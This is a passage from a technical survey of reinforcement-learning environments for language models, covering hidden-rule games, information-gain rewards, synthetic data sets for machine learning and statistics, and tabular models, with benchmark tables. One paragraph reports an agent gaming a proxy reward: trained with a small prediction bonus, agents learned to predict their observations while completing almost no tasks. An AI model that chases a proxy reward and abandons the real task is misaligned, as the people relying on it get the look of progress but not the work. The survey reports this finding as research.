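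Ning and colleagues tested 18 models between late July and mid-September 2026, without letting them run code. Each played the 17 private games five times, for a total of 1,700 levels:

| Model | Score, first five levels | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 414 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 405 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 399 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 389 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 249 |
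| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 262 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 203 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.9 | 194 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.9 | 240 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.1 | 132 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.9 | 132 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 112 |
| GLM-5.2-Max | 5.6 | 109 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.7 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.8 | 58 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2.7 | 57 |
| Dots-3-Note-Preview | 2.6 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 44 |

In a scaffold that could run programs, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 68.1 and Qwen3.8-27B's to 26.6. Ning and colleagues then gave credit only for winning moves that the model had worked out itself, and stopped counting at the first level where a program had worked them out. Under this rule, the scores fell to 4.4 and 5.9. Programs had done most of the searching, as they did for GPT-6.1 Sol in Lorup's tests.

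Ning and colleagues used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each solved level, a bonus of 0.5 for finishing the game, and a small penalty for every call to the model. They switched off the model's separate thinking phase to keep responses short. Training Qwen3.8-27B for thirty rounds took about 950 GPU-hours. On the private games, which used no rules that had appeared in training, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122.

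Training produced a small gain. The untrained model reaches 6.4 with extended thinking, so training did not fully make up for the lack of a thinking phase. Qwen3.5-9B did not improve, which Ning and colleagues attribute to a lack of useful reward signals.

They also tested the larger model, with thinking switched on, on four benchmarks that involve inferring rules:

| Benchmark | Measure | Before | Gain |
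|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | invented ciphers decoded | 73.8% | +4.8 |
| PhysGym, anonymous variables | equations recovered | 44.7% | +3.4 |
| WILT | wrong rules eliminated by the first five experiments | 86.3% | +2.3 |
| Failing to Falsify | tests that could refute the model's own hypothesis | 50.7% | +6.1 |

The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2. Taken separately, only the gains on CipherBank and WILT are clearly above zero. A second version of the training, which distributed credit differently, gained 2.7 points on average, so the effect is probably not due to chance in a single run.

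### What hiding costs

Both studies also tested the model with nothing left to discover. Shen and colleagues presented the five families from their main comparison in three forms. The untrained model scored 0.962 when it received the complete problem in writing and only had to return a plan. When it received the same numbers but had to act step by step through the tools, it scored 0.231. When it also had to find the numbers, it scored 0.204. Hiding the numbers therefore accounts for only 0.027 of the total drop of 0.758.

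Ning and colleagues gave models a card stating the rules of each validation game. The card raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, but Qwen3.8-27B's only from 8.0 to 10.1. With general advice of the same length instead, Opus 5 scored only 63.6, while Qwen scored 9.1, close to its score with the card.

The results for trained models help to explain the difference. The scores of the two environments are on different scales, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful:

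| Environment and solver | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| VHD-Play, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B untrained | 0.204 | 0.231 |
| VHD-Play, the same model trained | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Witness, Qwen3.8-27B untrained | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Witness, the same model after 10 rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |
| Witness, Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| Witness, GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 98.6 |

Neither of the two untrained models could act well on what it knew, so extra knowledge made little difference. A model that can act well gains a lot from knowing the rules in Witness, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in DiG-bench.

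In VHD-Play, even the trained model gains only 0.060, because there is little to infer. The warehouse instruction describes how stock, storage and truck costs work and leaves out only the demand, all of which three probes reveal. In Witness, the highlighted cells show where a path went wrong but not why, and several rules may fit the same rejections.

Probes also carry different penalties in the two environments. In the warehouse, a probe uses one of up to 1,000 turns, and the trained model's typical episode across that set of environments lasts only 31. In Witness, every test move lowers the score for the level. Claude Opus 5 cleared all five levels in 30 of 40 runs without the card and in all 40 with it. It could therefore often find out enough to win without the card, but it used moves to do so. Part of its 38-point gain with the card comes from avoiding those test moves rather than from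 getting information it had failed to infer.

A designer can run this test before any training. If a model fails even when it is shown the hidden process, its first gains will probably come from learning to act, regardless of what the environment was meant to teach.

### Inference or habits

Shen and colleagues think training mainly drew out abilities the model already had. The score of 0.962 on the written problems is good evidence that the model could do the mathematics. In one of their examples, a seven-period knapsack task, the untrained model probed all eight items but then planned one period at a time, spending 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods. The trained model planned all seven periods together and reached the optimum. In another task, the untrained model probed only four of eight items before it started to buy, while the trained model probed all eight.

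The share of episodes in which the model ran code with the Python tool rose from 50% to 79%, but Shen and colleagues estimate that this increase accounts for only 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443 across eight families.

They also point out that the trained model's word choices stayed close to the original's, with a divergence of 0.089 nats per token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the divergence adds up to about 46 nats over a 512-token response, which is enough for very different behaviour. The figure also cannot show whether a changed decision came from a new skill or an old one.

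In the table of families, the gains range from 0.46 to 0.73 where a probe uses only a turn, and from 0.07 to 0.26 where probes are limited or cost money. "Probe everything, then plan" is an excellent habit in the first kind of environment but impossible or wasteful in the second, where the agent has to decide what is worth knowing. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the trained model stopped after inspecting eight options for 27 and took the best, while the untrained model paid 134 to inspect all 14 and took the same one. But the average score in that family only rose from 0.310 to 0.376. Some of the difference in gains between the two kinds of environment comes from the scoring, because even a perfect agent usually cannot reach a score of 1 when probes are limited or paid.

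The Witness results support a similar conclusion with different evidence. Training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 37.6 points, from 10.1 to 47.7, when the rules were given on a card, but by only 7.9 points when they were hidden. Most of the improvement was in drawing valid paths under known rules, even though the training games never came with stated rules. Better path-drawing could also explain the whole gain with hidden rules. The best evidence that the model also became somewhat better at inference is its small gains on WILT and PhysGym.

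Before training, the model scored nearly as well without the rules as with them, so discovering them would hardly have helped. After training, it scores a third as well without them, so discovering them would now do more to raise a reward for winning levels. Longer training might therefore teach more inference. There is no sign of this yet. The run with the other credit scheme, tested after 20 rounds, scored 13.1 without the rules and 48.4 with them.

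Reward can also fail to teach a model to track something hidden. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which a language model acted in an environment governed by a hidden automaton. The reward never rose in any of the three runs, each of which lasted 300 rounds of training. The model learned the immediate task but did not learn to keep the running count that the automaton required.

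### Paying for information

If a reward for the final result teaches inference only slowly, a designer can also reward the experiments. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, explain why this may be necessary. A good question earns no reward if the model ignores the answer, and a model that asks poor questions gets little practice in using answers, so each weakness makes it harder for the model to learn to correct the other.

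They saw this in MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy from 41% to 61%. When they replaced every answer from the patient with "unknown", the untrained model lost 10.75 points but the trained one lost only 5.5, so training had made the model more accurate but less reliant on the patient's answers.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, marks each question as useful or useless according to whether the answer contained anything new. It then shifts credit within a rollout from useless questions to useful ones, without changing the final reward. A second set of marks records whether the model's confidence in the right answer rose. With both sets of marks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50.5% to 61.3% on MediQ and from 18.3% to 80.3% on a task of inferring a user's hidden preferences.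 Individual results vary a lot. When they reversed 10% of the marks in the preference task, the score fell to 40.0%, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0%.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, turn the stored answer into a reward for every question. They trained small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret word. After each reply, they look up the probability b that the model gives to the secret word and pay it in proportion to

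log(b after / b before),

or nothing if the probability fell. A question that raises the probability from 1% to 4% earns the same as one that raises it from 10% to 40%. A 4-billion-parameter model won 13.3% of games before reinforcement learning, 24.4% after training on a standard reward for winning, and 33.7% with the added payment. It also stayed ahead of the starting model when both had 128 attempts at each word. The training had therefore done more than make existing successes more frequent.

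This payment depends on luck. A player who asks "Is it a zebra?" at the start earns a fortune if it happens to be right. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this by paying for the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty over everything that could be hidden:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)],

where θ is the hidden thing, x the experiment, y its result and H the uncertainty in bits. Among 200 equally likely animals, a question that splits them in half is worth 1 bit, while the zebra question is worth only 0.045.

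The same calculation applies to the board with four resistors. With twelve equally likely faults, the initial uncertainty is 3.58 bits. A reading at B always leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 2.58 bits of information. A reading at A leaves between one and four candidates and provides 2.13 bits on average. The designer can compute these values exactly because they know which faults the generator can produce. The solver never sees these values and has to learn which readings tend to be informative.

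Kriz and colleagues had no such exact model for animals, so they used GPT-5 to estimate how likely each answer was for each of 200 animals. A small Gemma model trained on the resulting rewards won more games than before training, including games about plants, celebrities and countries. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained supplied the candidates and probabilities itself. Combined with a reward for winning, this method more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success, but a 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

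Evidence of transfer to medicine is weak. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on guessing games about diseases and tested it on MediQ. It led to the right diagnosis in 90 of 95 skin cases instead of 86, and in 83 of 92 cases from other specialties instead of 78. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Training with a wrong list of possibilities can make a model worse. Kriz and colleagues rewarded a model as if every animal were a mammal, so the question "Is it a mammal?" had no value, though it is an excellent first question when any animal is possible. The trained model was worse than the untrained one at identifying other animals, and even on mammals it did worse than a model trained on a mixture.

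Crediting hypotheses is riskier than crediting experiments. In Witness, Ning and colleagues gave extra credit to the calls in which the model first wrote down a rule that it still held at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every call the same credit, probably because the model can also hold a wrong rule until the end.

Small bonuses can also dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave agents a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. In versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation, the bonus's size hardly matters when every rollout in a group fails. Bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 produce the same advantages as bonuses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because the division cancels the scale. Eleven runs that kept the bonus collapsed. In simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting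 their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, since an agent that does nothing new is never surprised. Removing the division returned success to the level of training without the bonus, but no higher.

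## Training on synthetic data sets and testing on real ones

Scientists often study a hidden process only through a table of data that somebody else collected. A designer can imitate this by sampling a data set from a hidden statistical model and giving the solver the whole data set at once. The solver can analyse the data in many ways but cannot collect more. The designer can then test the trained solver on real data sets of the same kind.

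### Drawing a data set

The hidden process is usually a structural causal model. It consists of a graph showing which variables influence which, a function for each variable, and random noise. A generator for a table of patients might work like this:

1. Draw a graph. Here, severity influences treatment and recovery, and treatment influences recovery.
2. Draw the functions. Doctors treat a patient if severity plus noise exceeds 5. Recovery takes 10 days, plus 2 for each point of severity, minus 3 with treatment, plus noise.
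3. Draw the severity and the noise for each patient, and compute the other columns from them.
4. Store the model, and remove whatever the solver should not see.

Suppose severity averages 7 among treated patients and 3 among the others. The treated patients then take 10 + 14 − 3 = 21 days to recover on average, and the others take 16. Comparing these averages makes the treatment appear to add five days to recovery, when it actually shortens it by three. A solver given the severity column can correct for this. If the generator removes that column, the effect can no longer be identified, because a treatment that adds five days could produce the same table.

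In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) drew such models at random, using neural networks with random weights as the functions and hiding some of the variables. Their generator also reran individual cases with the opposite treatment but the same noise, which shows what would have happened to the same patient under that treatment. Hospitals can't observe this.

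### Machine learning on tiny data sets

In machine learning engineering, an agent writes code that trains a predictive model on a data set, and it has to wait for every run to finish. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 196 seconds per run on 60 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from real contests on the website Kaggle. At that speed, four rollouts of 20 runs each would take more than four hours of computing.

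Shrinking the real data sets would invalidate the contests' test sets and leaderboards. Zhou and colleagues' system, SandMLE, therefore invents new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. A language model extracts the structure of a real task, moves it to another subject and defines a hidden rule of the form

label = f(features) + noise.

Other copies of the model write the code that produces the data, the scoring program and the task description.

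SandMLE turned a real task, identifying animals in photographs, into a synthetic one, grading road damage from a moving car. The code draws 147 pictures of road surfaces with cracks and potholes, and adds more motion blur with each frame. It computes the correct label from properties of the picture, such as contrast and the share of pixels that lie on an edge. Across the synthetic tasks, the average run took 14 seconds.

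The generator also runs several standard methods on each data set to determine the thresholds for a median score and for bronze, silver and gold medals. A rollout earns up to 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission and the remaining 0.6 in steps for passing the thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 848 synthetic tasks with GRPO, then tested them on 22 real Kaggle contests. They compared them with the untrained models and with copies that had learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the 60 original tasks. The table shows how many of the 22 contests each version would have won a medal in:

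| Model | Untrained | Imitating Claude | SandMLE, rewarding only gold and formatting | SandMLE, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Two or three extra medals could be luck, though all three models improved. The results also depend on the scaffold. With AIDE, a scaffold not used in training, the largest model won three medals both before and after training.

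On MLE-Dojo, a collection of 62 further contests, the same model in AIDE made valid submissions in 77% of contests instead of 60%. But its average score, the share of human contestants it beat, rose only from 26.0 to 28.7. So part of the benefit was that the model submitted working entries more often, and the additional entries did not rank especially high. In another scaffold, its average score rose more, from 29.1 to 38.6.

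### Choosing a statistical test

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained models for a narrower job. The model receives a data set and a research question, such as whether a therapy reduces depression. It must choose a statistical test, run it and report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

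Their generator covers 27 statistical methods. For each one, a language model wrote a simulation. The researchers checked the simulations and ran them with different sample sizes, effect sizes and cover stories, which produced 8,642 simulated studies.

The answer key is the result of the standard analysis on the simulated data, even though the generator also stores the true effect. With a small effect and 30 patients, a competent analyst will often find nothing significant. A verifier that graded against the true effect would penalize that analyst and reward a flawed analysis that happened to match it.

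One simulated study compares the response times of two groups of web servers. A few requests are extremely slow, so the appropriate test is Mann–Whitney, which compares ranks. It gives p = 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.071 and leads to the opposite conclusion. To score an answer, the verifier converts each p-value to a position z on the normal curve and pays

0.9 · exp(−|z reported − z correct|), plus 0.1 for the right conclusion.

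Here the positions are 1.80 and 2.36, so the t-test earns about 0.52 and the rank test earns 1.

Miao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used *DAPO*'s version of reinforcement learning. They tested the models on P-Bench, 425 tasks that use real data from economics and biology papers and from medical teaching material. The answer keys come from rerunning the original or standard analysis, and experts checked each task. In the table, "conclusion" is the percentage of attempts with the right verdict, and "p-value" is the percentage that also had z within 0.5 of the correct value:

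| Model | Easy tasks: conclusion | Easy tasks: p-value | Hard tasks: conclusion | Hard tasks: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

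Training on simulated studies brought a small model roughly level with GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model from March 2026. Both training stages were necessary. On easy tasks, the smaller model's p-value score was 30.2 after imitation alone, 44.4 after reinforcement learning alone and 65.7 after both.

Much of the gain came from the model finishing the analysis more often. With one attempt per task, operational failures fell from 185 to 36. The model also chose better methods. Among attempts without an operational failure, the share that used the wrong method fell from 21% (50 of 240) to 7% (29 of 389).

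The trained model remained weak on data with deliberately added flaws, such as missing or impossible values. It got the p-value right in 23% of those tasks, compared with 57% of the clean ones. This may be partly because only 60 of the simulated studies contained such flaws, but these tasks were also harder for the untrained model.

### Models that read a table directly

A tabular foundation model does the inference without writing code. It takes a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Training is supervised, since the generator produces every label, and typically uses millions of synthetic tables.

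In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 400 million parameters entirely on tables from random causal models, then tested it on the 51 real data sets of the benchmark TabArena without adjusting it to any of them. TabFM beat AutoGluon 1.5, a program that fits and combines many models for each data set, in 72% of comparisons. It ranked first among foundation models with default settings, although it was practically tied with EXAONE-Tabular on classification. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that another model trained only on synthetic tables placed fourth among 109 entries on TabArena.

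These results concern predicting labels, which is easy to check on real tables. The causal structure behind a real table is much harder to check because there is no record of it. Zhu and colleagues tested their causal model on sales and law-school data, but software used an assumed causal graph to simulate the outcomes under the opposite treatment. On the law-school data, their model without that graph predicted the effect of changing the treatment no better than an earlier model of the same type.

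### Short programs for real recordings

An older experiment shows how badly transfer can fail. In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of numbers. Their generator combines simple pieces, such as a rising range, a repeated number or a fixed list, using operations such as reversing and interleaving. They trained a model called SeqCoder on a million programs and their outputs.

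On new synthetic sequences, the 8-billion-parameter version of SeqCoder wrote a correct program 92.5% of the time. It compressed the data to 38% of the original size, counting the sequences it failed on at full length, and so did better than the standard compressor gzip. The comparison favours SeqCoder, because its programs are measured in a code designed for the generator's functions.

SeqCoder succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on 128-number sequences from real audio, text and DNA. A program has to reproduce a recording exactly, including the background noise. The generator's programs contain at most five starting pieces of up to 25 numbers each, so none of them can print 128 numbers that follow no pattern. SeqCoder's training therefore did not cover even copying such an input in full.

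Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Gzip found enough structure in one kind of audio to reduce it to 62% of its size at this length. SeqCoder did better on shorter sequences, but a program can reproduce 16 numbers by simply listing them. When Yoran and colleagues trained a smaller version of SeqCoder on programs annotated with the result of each line, its accuracy on audio sequences of 64 numbers rose from 6.5% to at most 8.7%. Its accuracy on synthetic sequences fell from 86.6% to less than 78%.

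### A trend under the wrong noise model

The generator determines what the solver will regard as likely. Zhu and colleagues show that their training objective pushes a model towards the prediction

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | process) · P(process | data),

where the sum runs over all the processes that the generator can draw. By Bayes' rule, P(process | data) is proportional to P(data | process) · P(process). The last factor, the prior, is how often the generator draws that process. If it never does, the prior is zero, and no amount of data will lead the ideal solver to consider that process.

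Suppose a sensor takes one reading a day for five days and gives values of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 24. The true value rises by 1 a day, but the sensor failed on the last day and its reading is 10 too high. A solver has trained only on data with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Its best answer is the ordinary least-squares line, which rises by 3 a day, and its 95% interval for that slope would be narrow, from about 2.4 to 3.6.

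A second solver has trained on data in which each reading has a 5% chance of being a glitch, equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 units. Both solvers compare the true line with the least-squares line:

| Line | Errors on the five days | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 1 per day | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 100 |
| 8 + 3 per day | 2, 0, −2, −4, 4 | 40 |

Under normal noise, the second line is more likely by a factor of e^((100 − 40)/2), or about ten trillion. If glitches are possible, one bad reading explains the data much better than four moderately large errors, so the true line is more likely by a factor of about 26,000.

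The first solver calculates correctly. Its answer would have earned the highest expected reward in its training environment, so more training there would not help. Kriz and colleagues' model, which had trained as if every animal were a mammal, had a similar problem.

Tests on real data can reveal the same mistake. In one P-Bench task, the model must determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. A few extreme values make the relation highly significant in a straight-line analysis, but it is not significant in a rank-based test. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme values but still fitted a straight line. Fisher-R1 used the rank-based test.

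### Widening the prior

Drawing from a wider range of processes can make this kind of mismatch less likely. Kong and colleagues randomise the number of rows and columns, the share of categories, the missing entries and the label errors, so that real tables fall within the range seen in training.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of generator matters in *Shaping the Prior*. They trained the same small model separately on 40,000 tables from each of several generators and changed nothing else. The scores below are the average chance, on real data sets, that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing would score 0.5.

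| Generator | 21 TabArena data sets | 31 OpenML data sets |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 (random neural networks) | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL v1 (adds decision trees) | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL v2 (more varied) | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Five kinds of function, one kind per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| The same, with strong irregularities | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Several kinds of function within each table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
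| The same five kinds, both separate and mixed, with strong irregularities | 0.830 | 0.801 |

The irregularities include extreme values, missing entries and wrong labels. Adding them helped when each table used one kind of function, but brought no further gain once the generator also mixed several kinds. Bouadi and colleagues suspect that 40,000 tables are too few for a model to learn from so much variety. The gaps between generators might also be smaller with the millions of tables that such models normally train on. The three best generators in the comparison are the researchers' own, but because the experiment was controlled, it is hard to attribute a difference this large to anything except the data.

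A wide prior can still have gaps. *Seldon TFM family* reports that most of the other foundation models it tested fail on the parity of eight bits, where the label indicates whether a row contains an odd number of ones. Gaussian elimination can find this rule from a few clean rows. Random neural networks and decision trees seldom produce such rules, which probably explains the failures.

Adding real data is another remedy. *FTFM* (2026) describes later training stages that mix synthetic and real tables in equal parts. On a real table, the model is trained to predict one hidden column, so nobody needs to know the process behind the table. Alfarano and colleagues similarly used a few hundred problems from another source to correct much of the bias from backward construction.

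### Why some of the training carried over

SandMLE's planted rules don't have to resemble real ones, because in the real contests the agent writes code that fits a new model to the data instead of applying those rules. It can reuse the method of inspecting the data, trying a model, checking the score and revising. Fisher-R1 also learns methods that work on both simulated and real data. For example, Cox regression, which analyses the time until an event, works the same way for the laptop batteries in its simulated studies as for real patients. SeqCoder had no such general procedure to run on a recording, so it had to write down the hidden process directly, using what it had learned about the generator's programs.

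Having an accepted analysis also helps. Miao and colleagues could build the conditions for each method into their synthetic data because statisticians had already worked out when to use each one. They also kept only published results that they could reproduce and that experts approved. P-Bench therefore leaves out many questions on which competent analysts would disagree, and success on it may not extend to those questions.

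Finally, the solver in each successful case received all the data it needed for a reasonable answer. That alone does not ensure success, since SeqCoder also saw each sequence in full. But having the data meant that the solver could do well without knowing much about servers, tumours or roads. Such knowledge can still help. When Kong and colleagues let the language model Gemini write extra processing code for each data set, TabFM's predictions improved on 41 of the 51. For a table about the noise of aircraft wings, Gemini added the Reynolds number, which engineers use to describe airflow.

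## Tasks that need knowledge of the world

Gemini could suggest the Reynolds number because it had trained on engineers' writing. It could not have learned this from TabFM's synthetic tables, because they come from random causal models, which contain no information about aircraft. The designer of a hidden process can include only what they know. In medicine, law and business, no generator contains much of the knowledge a solver needs.

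### Counting facts

A reference work with a million independent facts, each with 1,024 equally likely options, would hold 10 million bits of information, because 1,024 is 2^10 and each fact would therefore hold 10 bits.

A reference work of 10 million bits is easy to store, since it takes up only 1.25 megabytes. A computer can draw a million facts at random in about a second, but they will describe a fictional world. To get facts about the real world, somebody has to run the drug trials, decide the court cases or watch the customers. A short program cannot replace this effort. There are 2^10,000,000 possible versions of the reference work, but fewer than 2^9,999,900 programs shorter than 9,999,900 bits, so fewer than one version in 2^100 can come from a program more than 100 bits shorter than the reference work itself. Hidden processes take so little work to specify because the designer doesn't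 care which bits the generator draws, as long as the generator keeps a copy.

Rewards also teach facts more slowly than text does. A sentence that states a 10-bit fact delivers all 10 bits at once, while a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per rollout. Learning a million such facts, or 10 million bits, from rewards therefore takes at least 10 million rollouts, and reaching that minimum requires a 50% chance of success every time. A solver that guesses a fact at random succeeds one time in 1,024, which yields about 0.011 bits on average. Even if it never repeats a guess, it needs about 512 attempts per fact, or about half a billion in total.

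The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes this comparison for whole training runs. Late in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, each token provides about 3 bits of information. A pass-or-fail rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Both figures are upper limits, though partial credit can raise the second. The bits also differ in value, because much of what a model can learn from web text is the exact wording of hastily written comments.

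Real facts are not fully independent either. A list of 1,000 drugs contains 499,500 pairs, but many interactions occur because one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another. A model that knows which enzymes each drug blocks, and which enzymes break it down, can predict many interactions it has never read about. Someone still has to identify those enzymes and find the pairs that are exceptions.

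### Facts, mechanisms and standards

Sometimes the designer lacks a fact that somebody else has recorded, such as whether two common drugs interact or how a court ruled in 1987. The designer can look it up or pay for it. The solver can look it up too if the environment includes a search tool.

In other cases nobody knows the mechanism. For example, a solver can't use a search tool to look up how a shop's customers will react to a price they have never seen, though real sales data might help. A designer can still write a simulator, but it will contain a guess about the customers, and training will reward the solver for learning that guess. Similarly, wrong statistical assumptions can teach a solver to treat a broken sensor as a steep trend.

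A task can also fail Wei's condition that people agree on what a good solution is. Two good lawyers may know the same cases and still disagree about which draft of a contract is better. The designer can impose a standard, such as preferring the shortest draft that contains twelve required clauses, but the model will then learn to write short contracts.

### Does reinforcement learning add facts?

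One reply is that the model picks up its facts in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only has to teach it to use them. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored the factual correctness of models' medical answers separately from their reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score from 0.39 to 0.42 and the knowledge score by 12.4 points. In models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, the knowledge score rose by only 2.2 points. A case study suggested that the models had learned to drop lines of reasoning that contained false claims, rather than learning new facts.

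In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer trivia questions without any reasoning, rewarding correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on the Natural Questions benchmark. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model must have stored many of these answers before training. The untrained models could usually produce them too when given 256 attempts per question, which suggests that training made rare correct answers common.

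The method failed on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the three main models started between 3.6% and 5.4% and none gained even one percentage point. Elsewhere, the most useful training questions were those the model had got wrong in all of 128 attempts. Training on these alone recovered 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for the same number of questions that it usually got right. The model produced some of the missing answers during training, and the reward then reinforced them. It can produce an answer it has never stored only by a lucky guess.

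Results in mathematics and physics are similar. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they started from. Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score, after subtracting the reverse cases. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and making fewer mistakes. Only the trained models solved 144 of the physics problems, and just 3.5% of these held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, supplying the missing physical set-up in five different ways. This gave no clear advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

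On-policy distillation, a related method, makes it easier to separate facts from skills. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used 25 random tables as facts. Each table gives an output digit for every pair of input digits, and no rule connects the entries. The students knew 20 of the tables and could carry out a chain of lookups. After learning from a teacher that could also combine separate branches of a calculation, they solved 79.1% of problems with new branching patterns, compared with 0.7% in a control group. When the teacher instead knew the other five tables, its students correctly answered only 13.1% of questions about them.

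That last figure understates what the students learned. Each question requires four lookups, so a student that had learned about 60% of the entries would get all four right only 13% of the time. Many entries did transfer, though less reliably than the skill. Facts transferred much better when Tang and Yang changed the training objective to give more weight to answers to which the teacher assigned high probability, even if the student did not. In their test on real questions, which used the original objective, mathematics scores rose by 6.5 points but recall of recent facts did not improve. Feedback from a teacher on every token provides far more information than a single reward, so reinforcement learning would probably add facts even more slowly.

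### Real laws and altered ones

Knowledge from pretraining helps a solver only if it matches the environment. *SciGame* tests this with 20 classical scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. A language model extracts each recent relation from its paper, and another checks it against the text. Each law also has an altered version, which may have a different exponent or an extra term.

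The solver has to predict the results for new inputs. It works without any observations, with four observations that the designers chose, or with experiments of its own. If it succeeds without observations, the answer must come from what it already knows or can derive from the task description. The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate enough, in percent, when it had no list of candidate laws:

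| Law | No observations | Four fixed observations | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, real | 56.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Classical, altered | 0.0 | 20.0 | 95.0 |
| Recent, real | 23.6 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| Recent, altered | 0.0 | 41.7 | 98.6 |

More than half of the successes on real classical laws needed no evidence. With four observations, the model could apparently recall the form of a real law and use the data to confirm it or determine the constants. For an altered law it also had to work out the form, and four observations were seldom enough. With no limit on experiments, it did nearly as well on altered laws as on real ones. Successful runs across the models mostly took 3 to 6 experiments for real recent laws and 9 to 64 for altered ones. The difference is a rough measure of how many experiments the right background knowledge saves.

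*SciGame* concludes that knowing a familiar law hinders a solver when the true law is different. The results fit this, but some altered laws also contain terms that the originals lack, which would make them harder even for a solver with no expectations. Using its own experiments, GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered laws' results well but recovered only 1.7% of those laws exactly, compared with 63.3% of the real classical laws.

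Weaker models benefited less from choosing their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted 63.9% of the real recent laws accurately from four fixed observations, but only 26.4% from experiments it chose itself. All the simulations are noise-free, and most concern physics.

A model that trained only on altered laws might learn to distrust correct textbooks, so a designer would want to include some real ones.

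### Borrowing facts from documents

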